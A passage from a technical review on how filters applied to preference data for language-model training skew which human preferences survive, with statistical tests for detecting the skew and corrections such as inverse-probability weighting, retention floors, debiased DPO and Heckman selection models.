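Lenders face a similar problem, because they learn whether an applicant repays only if they approve the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that repeatedly retraining a model on accepted cases alone can lead it to optimize the wrong objective. Granting a few loans by lottery would show whether rejected applicants would repay. Similarly, labelling a few of the pairs the model rejected shows which responses people prefer in them.

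The sample can serve as the unfiltered validation set if neither the main model nor any scoring model ever trains on it. Each round should use a new sample, because the current model writes different candidates from the previous one.

According to a rule of thumb in *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018), the margin of error for a percentage estimated from *n* cases is at most about 1/√*n*, so 400 pairs are enough for an estimate within five points. The rule applies to each group separately. A 2% sample of a 60,000-pair dataset contains 1,200 pairs, which gives a margin of about three points overall. But a group that supplied 2% of the labels would have only 24 pairs in that sample, and a margin of about 20 points.

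It is therefore better to sample small groups more heavily and record each pair's chance of selection, so the team can weight the results back to the true proportions. Even a large sample contains only the prompts people sent and the responses the model wrote.

### Test 5: train a second model on random pairs

The earlier tests examine only the data. To find out whether the filter changed the model, the team should train a second model on a random subset of the candidates and compare the two. Both models should have the same starting checkpoint, settings and amount of text, so that only the selection differs. If the filter tends to select long answers, matching the number of pairs isn't enough, because the filtered model would train on more text.

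The closest published experiment is by Zeng and colleagues, from July 2026. It studied supervised fine-tuning, so the data contained no preference pairs. Using about 300,000 examples and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the team compared random selection with three rules that chose examples during training. One rule favoured examples on which the current model had a high loss, another favoured high scores from a quality judge or similar measure, and the third favoured variety. Their procedure, Alignment Drift Auditing, compares each model with the one trained on randomly selected examples on eight kinds of behaviour, and calculates enrichment ratios for the selected data. The team also designed a fourth selector to limit the side effects of selection.

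The table shows the main results when each rule selected 10% of the data, averaged over three random seeds.

| | Random | High loss | High quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 67.9 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 69.4 |
| Refuses harmful requests (%) | 81.2 | 76.9 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Refuses harmless requests (%) | 9.6 | 11.3 | 14.4 | 10.4 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 184 | 202 | 207 | 189 |
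| Truthfulness score | 42.1 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| Sycophantic errors (%) | 24.7 | 28.5 | 26.8 | 25.4 |
| Enrichment of long answers | 1 expected | 1.42 | 1.68 | 1.07 |
| Enrichment of refusal phrases | 1 expected | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Enrichment of agreement with the user | 1 expected | 1.31 | 1.22 | 1.06 |

The models trained on high-loss and high-quality examples scored within a point of each other on the task, but their rates of refusing harmful requests differed by eight points. A team that looked only at task scores could have chosen either without noticing the difference.

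Zeng and colleagues conclude that the selected data predict the direction of the change. This holds for length, since the quality rule over-represented long answers by a factor of 1.68 and its model produced the longest answers. It doesn't hold for refusals, since the high-loss rule over-represented refusal phrases by a factor of 1.25, but its model refused harmful requests less often than the model trained on randomly selected data. Enrichment ratios can therefore suggest where to look, but training the second model is still necessary.

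The paper also combines the eight changes into a single drift score, but the printed scores are hard to reconcile with its formula. The formula divides each change by the standard deviation between random seeds, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root. The high-loss rule scores 0.42, so no behaviour can have moved by more than 0.42 standard deviations, unless the team gave some behaviours a weight below one. But refusal of harmful requests fell by 4.3 points under this rule, which would require a standard deviation of more than 10 points. For the quality rule, the rise in refusals of harmless requests would require a standard deviation of more than 13 points, although the average rate is only 9.6%. The experiment couldn't have detected any of these changes with that much noise. The printed scores were probably scaled in some other way, so the signed change in each behaviour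 is safer to use.

Even the signed changes need caution, because the main results report the spread only for the task score. The team counted a behaviour as changed if a bootstrap interval, made by resampling the seeds, excluded zero. With three seeds, this test amounts to checking whether all three moved in the same direction, which happens by chance a quarter of the time. The team corrected for testing eight behaviours, but that can't make up for having so few seeds. Six seeds that all moved in the same direction would be much better evidence, because that happens by chance only about 3% of the time.

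Comparing seeds also shows how much two models differ when trained on the same data. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) studies cases where a fairness measure improves although the model has got worse. Pairs of models that differed only in their seed produced such cases at a rate of 55%. A team should therefore train at least two models on random subsets and use the difference between them as the baseline.

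Many teams already train the model they need for this test. Lee and colleagues, for example, compared a model trained on their selected third of UltraFeedback with one trained on a random third. In one setting, the first model had a win rate of 25.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 4.9% for the second. They tested both models only on general chat benchmarks, as did most of the teams that built the filters described earlier. With little extra work, they could also have compared the models' losses for each group in a random-retention sample.

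The team should repeat the comparison after any later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), two versions of a model were trained on different text at the end of pretraining. They then learned a new task about equally well, but one lost more of its tendency to refuse harmful requests than the other. A filter might likewise leave a difference that appears only after the next stage of training.

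If the filtered and random models behave differently and none of the measured features explains the difference, a method from Hu and colleagues offers a further check. It searches for the written instruction that would make an untrained model best fit the kept pairs. For almost every model they tried, at least one of three searches on the sycophancy or misalignment data found an instruction that reflected the hidden trait. Searches on random pairs nearly always returned something generic. They tested only data selected to carry a trait, so a weaker accidental effect may be harder to find.

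Comparing the two models can't reveal a gap in the candidates themselves, because a random subset has the same gap.

### Test 6: plant known preferences

The most targeted test is to add pairs that express a known minority preference and count how many remain at the end. The team also needs control pairs, which express common preferences but are similar in topic, length and writing quality. Both sets should enter at the start of the pipeline so that they pass through every stage, including undocumented ones.

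Good planted pairs come from people who hold the preference and have confirmed their choice. The country-specific labels that Oh and colleagues used are one possible source, but the team shouldn't choose only the labels that a reward model contradicts. A filter built on a similar model would delete those labels by construction, so the team would learn nothing new from the test.

Hickey and colleagues give a standard formula for the number of pairs needed in each set. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two retention rates the test should be able to tell apart, and *p̄* is their average, then

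$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so when no difference exists, the test will still report one 5% of the time. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test will detect a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time.

| Retention of control pairs | Retention of minority pairs | Pairs needed in each set |
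|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | About 80 |
| 80% | 70% | About 290 |
| 80% | 75% | About 1,090 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. A small team can therefore detect a filter that removes minority preferences at twice the normal rate, but ruling out a five-point difference takes more than 2,000 pairs for a single preference.

These numbers are valid only if the pairs are independent. Eighty pairs made from ten wordings of each of eight opinions contain much less information than 80 independent pairs, because a filter that deletes one wording of an opinion will probably delete the others. If survival has a correlation of 0.5 between wordings of the same opinion, the 80 pairs contain only about as much information as 15 independent ones.

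Testing many preferences also requires larger sets of pairs. With 20 separate tests at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the level for each test to 0.25% reduces that chance to about 5%, but nearly doubles the number of pairs needed to tell 80% from 60%, to about 155.

The procedure needs small changes for some pipelines. If the cutoff is a percentile, adding thousands of planted pairs could move it, so the team should score them separately against the existing cutoff. If the pipeline reduces weights instead of deleting pairs, the team should compare average weights. If the model labels its own responses, the team can plant a candidate response that the minority would prefer and count how often the model picks it as the winner.

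No published study seems to have run this test on a preference filter, although every part of it is routine. A preference that fails the test is at risk, but one that passes may still be lost in practice, because people rarely express their preferences as neatly as they appear in planted pairs. The test also covers only the preferences the team thought to include.

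## Correcting for a filter whose rule is known

Survey researchers usually have to guess why some people didn't answer. A developer who wrote the filter for their preference data can calculate the chance that it keeps any given pair, then use those probabilities to undo much of the distortion.

Estimated inclusion probabilities are a poor substitute for known ones. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines tests of model reasoning that count only the problems a model answered correctly. There, correcting the result with probabilities estimated from each problem's number of steps removed only 23% of the bias, and a more flexible estimate removed 34%.

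### Weighting each pair by its chance of survival

The standard correction is inverse-probability weighting, which divides each surviving pair's loss by its retention probability. Suppose there are *N* candidate pairs, and pair *i* has DPO loss ℓ*ᵢ* and retention probability *qᵢ*. Let *Sᵢ* be 1 if the filter keeps the pair and 0 if it doesn't. The weighted loss is

$$\hat L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{S_i}{q_i}\,\ell_i$$

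Dropped pairs contribute nothing, so the developer can compute this from the surviving pairs alone. The average of *Sᵢ* over many runs of the filter is *qᵢ*, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat L\big] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{q_i}{q_i}\,\ell_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i$$

This is the loss on the unfiltered data. The two *q*s cancel regardless of what the filter took into account, so the correction works even when the chance of keeping a pair depends on its label or on a scoring model trained on that pair. It fails only if some *qᵢ* is zero, because that pair's loss is then missing from every run.

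*TUR-DPO* (2026) presents a variant of DPO that weights each pair, and finds that a weighted Bradley–Terry fit recovers the true preference probabilities if the weights are independent of the label, given the pair. Inverse-probability weights do depend on the label, but they still recover the true probabilities because the filter depended on the label too, and the product of the retention probability and the weight is 1 for every pair.

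The earlier soft filter kept 5,600 of 7,000 labels for the short medical answer and 600 of 3,000 for the detailed one. The retention probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, so the weights are 1.25 and 5:

$$5{,}600 \times 1.25 = 7{,}000 \qquad 600 \times 5 = 3{,}000$$

The 70–30 split is back, but the estimate is less precise than one from the full data. Statisticians often describe the loss with the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted pairs that would be as informative:

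$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{5{,}600 \times 1.25^2 + 600 \times 5^2} \approx 4{,}200$$

That is 4,200 out of the original 10,000. This figure is still too high, because the formula assumes that a pair's weight is unrelated to its label. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 600 labels for the detailed answer, each of which counts five times. If we calculate the variance of the estimated split directly, we find that the weighted data are about as informative as 2,600 pairs drawn at random.

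Weighting also stops the drift that repeated filtering causes. If training reproduces the restored split, the model starts the second round with a probability of 0.7 for the short answer instead of 0.9. The weights for that round are 1.43 and 3.33, and the effective sample size rises to 5,000.

### Repairing a hard cut

A hard cut removes every pair it rejects, so reweighting the remaining pairs can't correct the loss. The remedy is a retention floor, which means the pipeline keeps a small random share of the rejected pairs and gives them a larger weight.

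In the medical example, the cut at a loss of 1 rejected all 3,000 labels for the detailed answer. If the team keeps 10% of them, it trains on 7,000 pairs with a weight of 1 and about 300 with a weight of 10. This restores the 70–30 split with an effective sample size of about 2,700. The table shows how the result changes with the floor. Its last column gives the number of random pairs that would estimate the split equally well.

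| Rejected pairs kept | Detailed labels kept | Weight | Effective sample size | Equivalent random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 100 | 330 | 140 |
| 5% | 150 | 20 | 1,490 | 700 |
| 10% | 300 | 10 | 2,700 | 1,370 |
| 25% | 750 | 4 | 5,260 | 3,230 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 2 | 7,690 | 5,880 |

With a 10% floor, the 7,300 surviving pairs give no more information about this question than 1,370 random pairs would. The loss of precision mainly affects divided questions, because a question loses none if the filter rejects none of its pairs.

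Weighting restores the average of the lost pairs but not their variety. Van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, point out that a region with few samples still lacks detail after weighting. If the 3,000 labels for detailed answers covered 200 medical topics evenly, each topic would have 15, and a 10% lottery would leave about 41 topics with none. Van Tulder and Loog also built an example in which a few heavily weighted outliers made a classifier worse than one trained on a random sample, although they found this hard to trigger on purpose.

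Capping the weights limits the influence of rare pairs but brings back part of the bias. With a cap of 5 instead of 10, the 300 pairs count as only 1,500 pairs, and the short answer's share rises from 70% to 82%.

In a pipeline with several filters, the lottery should come first and exempt the winning pairs from every later stage. If each of two stages instead had its own 10% floor, a pair that failed both would have a 1% chance of survival and a weight of 100. The exemption must also cover undocumented steps, such as a script that removes unusually long answers, or the recorded probabilities will be wrong.

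Candidates can also be drawn at random with unequal probabilities. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* optimises a probability distribution over comparisons and then draws the training pairs from it, so the developer knows every pair's chance of selection. A fixed rule, such as always pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest, gives all other pairs zero chance of selection, so inverse-probability weighting cannot correct for their absence. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026), which picks pairs from a pool of the model's responses, describes the resulting bias as inherent.

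Weighting restores mistaken labels along with dissenting ones. Suppose that 75% of people prefer the short answer and everyone picks the wrong one 10% of the time. The labels split 70–30, and the weights restore that split instead of the true 75–25. The team has only 300 rejected pairs to check, so it can ask the annotators who labeled them again. But it should also check a sample of the labels that passed the filter. If it corrects mistakes only among the rejected labels, the short answer's share comes out at 77.5%, because the labels that mistakenly favor the short answer remain.

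A team that mainly wants a smaller dataset may not need a filter. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied online DPO on models with up to 7 billion parameters. They compared random selection with an active method that chose prompts on which the model was uncertain and then the pairs with the largest gaps in implicit reward. The active method took about 20 times as long per cycle and gave negligible gains in win rate. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, by preventing the large loss of general ability that random selection sometimes caused during harmlessness training. Lee and colleagues tested only one active method, but random selection with equal odds needs no correction, so the result favours trying it first.

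### Adding an offset instead of a weight

An older method from medical statistics avoids large weights. Researchers studying a rare disease often recruit all the patients they can find and only a few healthy people, then correct for the imbalance. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) extends this method to studies where the chance of selection varies with a person's characteristics.

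Their method uses the relation from Bayes' rule described earlier, in which a filter shifts the log-odds of a label by the logarithm of the ratio of the two retention probabilities. The developer can put that shift into the loss as a known constant:

$$\ell = -\log\sigma(m_\theta + b), \qquad b = \log\frac{q(\text{this label})}{q(\text{opposite label})}$$

For the soft filter, *b* is +1.39 for a label favouring the short answer and −1.39 for one favouring the detailed answer. The kept labels have log-odds of log(5,600/600), or 2.23, in favour of the short answer. The offset *b* accounts for 1.39 of this, so the model learns a margin of 0.85, which corresponds to a 70–30 preference for the short answer.

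This also requires the retention probability of the opposite label. If the scoring model trained on the pair, the developer can't compute that probability just by swapping the labels, because the opposite label would have produced a different scoring model. Inverse-probability weighting doesn't have this problem.

Fithian and Hastie also show that it can be better to favour labels to which a model gives a low probability. They keep each label with a probability equal to one minus the probability that a preliminary model gives it. In the medical example, this keeps 1,400 labels for the short answer and 2,400 for the detailed one. After the correction, these 3,800 pairs are as informative about the split as 4,200 random ones, whereas the 6,200 pairs from the opposite filter were only as informative as 2,600. A developer who needs fewer pairs could therefore favour unlikely labels, provided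 that the loss includes the offset. The rule from Qi and colleagues also favours them, but with no correction it would teach the model the minority's answer. Unlikely labels also include more mistakes, so the method magnifies any noise in the dataset.

The offset can fail badly if the model is too simple. In an invented example, Fithian and Hastie suppose that eating oatmeal raises the risk of a disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. If a model with a single effect for oatmeal is fitted to the full population, oatmeal multiplies the estimated odds of disease by about 4. If the same model is fitted to a sample with equal numbers of patients and healthy people, the corrected multiplier is 0.44, which makes oatmeal look protective. Local sampling avoids this inconsistency if the preliminary model is good enough, and inverse-probability weighting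 avoids it because it targets the full population's loss. Fithian and Hastie worked with logistic regression, so using the offset in DPO is an untested extension.

### Pairs chosen one at a time

The formulas above treat each pair's survival as a separate draw. In active learning, a model instead chooses which examples people should label next, usually from a fixed pool and without choosing any example twice. Every choice changes the remaining pool and may change the model's next preference. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derive weights for this case. If a team draws *M* examples from a pool of *N*, let *r_m* be the probability of choosing the *m*th example at that moment, divided by what the probability would be if all the remaining examples were equally likely. The example's weight is

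$$v_m = 1 + \left(\frac{1}{r_m} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

When all remaining examples are equally likely to be chosen, the expression in brackets is zero and every weight is 1. When a team draws 1,000 pairs from 10,000, the first pair gets a weight of 1.90 if it was half as likely as average to be chosen, and 0.55 if it was twice as likely. If the team labels the whole pool, every weight becomes 1 because no pairs are left out.

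As before, every example needs some chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning a fixed ranking into probabilities, or choosing at random some of the time. They also calculate that if a rule never selects some examples, the estimate of the average loss is too low by the amount those examples contribute. In the medical example, the true average loss is 0.64. The 3,000 labels excluded by the hard cut contribute 0.48, so the estimate would be 0.16.

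The weights removed the bias in their experiments but didn't always produce a better model. For linear regression, training with the weights gave much better predictions. For a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits, weighted training slightly reduced accuracy, even though the weighted estimates were unbiased and varied less.

Their explanation is that overfitting makes the training loss look lower than the true loss, while choosing hard examples makes it look higher. These errors partly cancel, so correcting only the error from choosing hard examples can make the model worse. This argument against correction is weaker for filters that delete dissenting labels than for filters that keep hard pairs. A filter that keeps easy pairs lowers the apparent loss, just as overfitting does, so the errors add up.

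### Weights in large models

Importance weights can also lose their effect when a network is large enough to fit every training label. Each pair's loss then falls towards zero, and multiplying it by ten changes little. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) reviews work showing that, with common losses, importance weights may not change the final model when the classes can be separated perfectly, and that they affect larger models less than smaller ones.

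The weights still change what a model learns early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only ten each. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but not the rare ones until step 183. With weights, it could do both by about step 70. In their simplified model of this effect, training ends at the same point with or without weights.

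Some preference data can be fitted exactly and some cannot. If many annotators label the same two medical answers and disagree, no model can fit all their labels, so the weights continue to matter however long training lasts. But most datasets have one label per pair, and a large model could memorise a physician's label on one prompt and a patient's on another. The weights would then lose much of their effect. Preference training usually stops after a few passes over the data, which should help preserve that effect. Training for longer to strengthen the correction would probably weaken it.

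Weights also interact with the training software. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) selects and weights examples for fine-tuning language models. Adding the weights made performance worse when they were calculated from raw gradients, and helped only once the calculation allowed for how the optimiser rescales updates. The weights are meant to favour useful examples, not to undo selection, so this is only indirect evidence. Gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shrinks unusually large updates, may also shrink precisely the updates from dissenting pairs with a weight of 10, so a team should check how often clipping occurs.

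Weights are safest in evaluation, where the model isn't being trained and so can't overfit. Farquhar and colleagues recommend them there, and *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same formula to estimate a language model's loss from a small number of chosen test examples. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) notes that if examples could be drawn in proportion to their loss, the estimate would vary less than one from a random sample. A team that doubts that weights help in training can still apply them to its validation set. If the weighted validation loss is much higher than the unweighted one, the filter underrepresents cases that the model handles badly.

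### Adding a preference model

Weighting uses only the surviving labels. A preference model can instead predict the missing labels, which works if the predictions are correct. Doubly robust estimation starts from the predictions and uses weighted labels to correct their errors. In many settings, the result is correct if either the predictions or the weights are correct.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to preference training. It estimates how often a new model's responses would beat those of the reference model that wrote the training responses. One way to do this is to judge the new responses with a preference model. Another is to reweight the existing labels, giving more weight to responses that the new model is more likely to produce. The paper's estimator combines the two by adding the preference model's weighted errors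 on the existing labels to its predictions. The remaining bias is at most about the product of two errors, one in the preference model and one in the estimate of the reference model. If both errors are 10%, the bias is on the order of 1%.

They tested this on film reviews, where they knew the true answers. When the preference predictions were random and the reference model was wrong, the estimate was poor and hardly improved beyond 800 pairs. Correcting either one reduced the error substantially. They also trained models by maximising the estimate. On a summarisation task with an inaccurate reference model, their method beat seven variants of DPO in 57.5–98.5% of comparisons, as judged by GPT-4o. On Anthropic's dialogues, the version based on Bradley–Terry did about as well as DPO, and a version with a more flexible preference model did best.

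This protects against a wrong preference model or a wrong reference model, but not against a filter. The theory assumes that the reference model wrote both responses independently and that the data include the label for every pair. If the soft filter has already run, a preference model trained on the kept labels predicts that the short answer wins 90% of the time. Its average error on those labels is zero, so the correction leaves the estimate at 90%.

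To cover filtering, the estimate has to average the predictions over all the candidates, including dropped ones, and divide the errors by the retention probabilities. For the share of people who prefer response 1, this gives

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat g_i + \frac{S_i}{q_i}\,(Z_i - \hat g_i)\right]$$

Here *Zᵢ* is 1 if the label favours response 1 and 0 otherwise, and *ĝᵢ* is the predicted chance that *Zᵢ* is 1. With *ĝ* at 0.9, the weighted errors average −0.2, and the estimate returns to 0.7. Evaluating a new model would also require giving each error the original weight for how likely that model is to write the response.

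The double protection fails when the filter depends on the label. Suppose the preference model is exactly right, at 0.7, but the developer wrongly assumes that the filter kept 62% of both kinds of label. The kept labels favour the short answer far more than the model predicts, so the formula changes a correct prediction to 0.90. Correcting for a margin filter therefore requires accurate retention probabilities. A correct preference model can compensate for wrong ones only if the filter ignores the label once the texts are known.

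### Subtracting the judge's error

When a model supplies the labels, restoring its full set of labels isn't enough, because they may not match what people prefer. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use a smaller set of human labels to estimate and subtract the difference. Their debiased DPO works as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary DPO loss on a large set of pairs with AI labels.
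2. Ask the same AI judge to label the pairs that people have labelled.
3. On those pairs, compute the loss with the AI labels minus the loss with the human labels.
4. Subtract the average difference from the loss in step 1.

If the human-labelled responses came from a different source, a further weight makes them represent the responses in the large set. With *wᵢ* for this weight, *N* AI-labelled pairs and *n* human-labelled ones, the loss is

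$$\hat L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI set}} \ell(\text{AI label}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human set}} w_i\big[\ell(\text{AI label}) - \ell(\text{human label})\big]$$

Suppose an AI judge prefers the short medical answer 85% of the time, and people prefer it 70% of the time. Researchers can measure this 15-point gap on the human-labelled subset and subtract it to get the loss that a 70–30 split would have produced.

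Xia and colleagues tested the method with judges they had deliberately biased. The labels they treated as correct made up 20% of the data. The table shows win rates in percent. Each task uses a different opponent, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Task | What the judge favours | DPO on the mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | The response listed first | 83.1 | 86.8 | 89.9 |
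| Summaries | Longer responses | 71.8 | 74.6 | 81.6 |
| Dialogue | Text the judge finds probable | 57.0 | 59.7 | 64.5 |

Debiasing closed between 29% and 55% of the gap. On summaries, it raised the win rate from 67.1% to 69.5% even when only 5% of the labels were correct. But no people labelled pairs for these experiments. A sentiment model supplied the correct labels for the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the other tasks and also judged the results in the table. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so the quoted margins of error don't include differences between training runs. The experiments are decent evidence that the method can move a model from one judge's preferences towards another's.

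A pipeline whose model labels its own responses could use this correction directly, but the human-labelled subset has to be chosen without the filter. If the filter keeps only human labels that the model agrees with, the AI and human labels in that subset are identical and the estimated error is zero. A sample retained at random and labelled by humans would work, with weighting if some groups were more likely to be selected.

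The correction could also lead a flexible model to memorise a few pairs on which the human and the judge disagree. In DPO, reversing a label changes a pair's loss by exactly its margin, so each disputed pair adds a term proportional to its margin to the correction, and the other pairs add nothing. Unlike the ordinary loss, that term has no lower limit, so the model could keep lowering the loss by pushing the margins on those few pairs ever further. The theory excludes this by assuming bounded rewards, so in practice a team should limit training or the size of the margins.

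Large weights may be impractical here too. Xia and colleagues also developed a method that doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption and by default limits weights to between 0.8 and 1.25. Widening that range to between 0.7 and 1.43 slightly reduced win rates. These weights differ from retention weights because they compare models' probabilities for whole responses, but a weight of 10 is far outside the range that worked.

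### Making the kept set resemble the pool

All of these corrections repair the loss after selection. Zeng and colleagues, whose audit compared selectors with random choice, also propose changing the selection itself. Their method, Alignment-Aware Selection, chooses a set *S* from a pool *P* by maximising

$$\sum_{i \in S} s_i \;+\; \lambda\, c(S) \;-\; \rho\,\big\lVert \mu(S) - \mu(P)\big\rVert^2$$

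The score *sᵢ* is the one the original filter would use, and *c* rewards variety. The vector μ contains the averages of the measured attributes, such as the average length or the share of refusals, so the last term penalises a kept set whose averages differ from the pool's. The constants λ and ρ set the strength of each term. The algorithm adds one example at a time, and once long answers are too common in the set, it lowers the scores of the remaining long answers.

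Zeng and colleagues added the parts of the method separately to a selector that favours high quality, keeping 10% of the data:

| Selector | Task score | Helpfulness win rate (%) | Change in answer length | Overall drift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 71.6 | 56.2 | 12.3 | 0.36 |
| With balanced topics | 71.5 | 56.0 | 10.8 | 0.29 |
| With balanced style | 71.4 | 55.7 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
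| With balanced refusals | 71.3 | 55.5 | 6.2 | 0.18 |
| Full method | 71.4 | 56.1 | 3.1 | 0.13 |

Balancing topics had little effect on length, which supports the earlier point that a filter can preserve every topic and still change how the model answers. The full method lowered the task score by only 0.2 points. The drift scores have the scaling problem described earlier, so the individual behaviours are more informative. With the full method, the model refused 10.5% of harmless requests, compared with 14.4% for quality alone and 9.6% for random selection. Its rate of sycophantic errors was 25.2%, compared with 26.8% for quality alone and 24.7% for random selection.

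The method needs no retention probabilities or large weights, but it protects only measured attributes. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning examples. For preference pairs, the measured attributes would have to include which response won, because a set could match the pool's topics and lengths perfectly and still contain only pairs in which the shorter response won.

Matching overall averages can also hide a loss within groups. In the earlier example, 80% of 200 physicians and 30% of 800 patients preferred the detailed answer, or 40% overall. A kept set in which 40% of each group prefers it would match both the overall preference and the share of physicians but lose the difference between the groups. A team can fix this by adding the combination, "a physician who preferred the detailed answer", as a separate attribute. The number of combinations grows quickly, so the team would have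 to choose the ones it cares about most.

### Choosing a correction

| Method | What it needs | What it repairs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery with equal odds | A willingness to give up the filter | Nothing, because it creates no selection bias | May leave fragile models less stable |
| Inverse-probability weights | The retention probability of each kept pair, always above zero | The loss on the full pool, even if the filter used the label | Rare pairs get huge weights, and a large model may memorise them |
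| Retention floor | A lottery among rejected pairs, with a record of its odds | The zero probabilities left by a hard cut | A small floor leaves few examples of each lost preference |
| Offset in the loss | Retention probabilities for both possible labels | The split of labels, without large weights | Can give the wrong answer if the model is too simple |
| Active-learning weights | The probability of each choice when it was made | Bias from choosing pairs one at a time | Can slightly hurt neural networks when the chosen examples are hard |
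| Doubly robust estimate with retention weights | Texts of all candidates, a preference model and retention probabilities | Errors in the preference model | Wrong probabilities spoil it if the filter used the label |
| Debiased DPO | Human labels on pairs that the filter didn't choose | Systematic errors in AI labels | Finds no error if the filter chose the human-labelled pairs |
| Alignment-Aware Selection | Measured attributes for the whole pool | Differences in those attributes between the kept set and the pool | Misses unmeasured attributes and combinations |

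For a hard margin filter, the most practical starting point is probably a 10–25% retention floor with weights, plus a random sample held out of training to check the result. If the model also produces the labels, debiased DPO fits better. None of these methods can recover a preference for a kind of response that never appeared among the candidates.

Restoring the population's proportions also does not settle what the model should do when people disagree. A model trained on the restored 70–30 split will still tend to give everyone the short answer. *MixDPO* (2026) did not study a filter, but it found a related pattern in two preference datasets. After ordinary DPO, education groups that supplied few comparisons tended to have below-average margins. Averaging over all comparisons largely hid this pattern, while weighting each education group equally showed more of it.

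The choice of average can reverse which answer is favoured. Among the physicians and patients together, 40% prefer the detailed answer, so counting each person equally favours the short one. Counting the two groups equally gives the detailed answer 55%. A developer could also give physicians and patients different answers, if the model can tell who is asking. The retention probabilities are the same in all three cases, so the developer has to choose among them on other grounds.

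## Estimating preferences that were never recorded

Most of these corrections need retention probabilities, and many teams don't have them. A vendor may sell a dataset without disclosing how it was filtered, or somebody may have deleted the rejected pairs to save space. Economists have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s, and teams can sometimes use their method to estimate what a filter removed without knowing its rule.

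### Heckman's two equations

In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, Heckman (1977) considered women's wages, which researchers can observe only for women who have jobs. A regression on working women may suggest that having children lowers wages, even if it only affects who takes a job. His solution, published in final form in 1979, uses one equation for the quantity of interest and another for whether it is recorded.

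For preference data, let *dᵢ* be how strongly the annotator of pair *i* prefers the detailed answer to the short one, and let *sᵢ* be a score that decides whether the pair survives:

$$d_i = x_i^{\top} b + u_i \qquad\qquad s_i = x_i^{\top} c + g z_i + v_i, \quad \text{kept if } s_i > 0$$

Here *xᵢ* contains recorded features such as topic and length, and *zᵢ* is a variable that affects survival but not preference. The errors *uᵢ* and *vᵢ* cover everything the features leave out, such as the annotator's profession. Their correlation, ρ, is negative if people who prefer detail lose more of their labels than the features predict.

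The bias comes from *vᵢ*. A pair survives only if *vᵢ* is large enough, so the kept pairs have above-average values of it. If the two errors are correlated, the average of *uᵢ* among the kept pairs isn't zero either. When both errors follow a joint normal distribution with variance 1, the average preference among kept pairs is

$$\mathbb{E}[d_i \mid \text{kept}] = x_i^{\top} b + \rho\,\frac{\phi(t_i)}{\Phi(t_i)}, \qquad t_i = x_i^{\top} c + g z_i$$

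where Φ(*tᵢ*) is the pair's chance of survival and φ(*tᵢ*) is the height of the bell curve at *tᵢ*. With ρ at −0.5, the last term is −0.10 for pairs with a 90% chance of survival, −0.40 at 50% and −0.88 at 10%. An ordinary regression omits this term, so any feature related to survival picks up its effect, as having children did in the wage example.

Heckman's remedy is to estimate each pair's chance of survival, calculate the missing term from it, and add that term to the preference equation as a feature. The first step requires a record of the dropped pairs' features, but not their labels. Heckman calls a sample censored if an analyst can use it to estimate the chance of survival, and truncated if not. A team that kept no record of its dropped pairs has a truncated sample, so it can't use this method unless it knows the survival rates from elsewhere.

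### A variable that affects only survival

The variable *z* must affect whether a label survives the filter but have no direct effect on preference, a requirement called an exclusion restriction. Without such a variable, the extra term depends on the same features as the preference itself and is close to a straight line over much of its range. The model then can't be used to distinguish annotators disliking long answers from the filter removing labels that favour long answers, without relying on the exact shape of the bell curve, which nobody has checked.

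A random processing budget is a plausible candidate. For each batch of labelled pairs, the pipeline keeps the top 50%, 70% or 90%, with the percentage chosen at random. The budget affects which pairs are kept, but it can't affect the annotators' choices because they have already been made.

A preference label records which response won but not by how much, so the analyst has to fit both equations together as a bivariate probit, a model for two yes-or-no outcomes with correlated errors. A probit uses the normal curve where Bradley–Terry uses σ, which gives Thurstone's model, an older relative of Bradley–Terry, as Cattelan (2012) explains in the review *Models for Paired Comparison Data*.

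Suppose that 30% of annotators prefer the detailed answer and ρ is −0.6. The probit model then implies these shares:

| Share of the batch kept | Share of kept labels for the detailed answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 13% |
| 70% | 18% |
| 90% | 25% |
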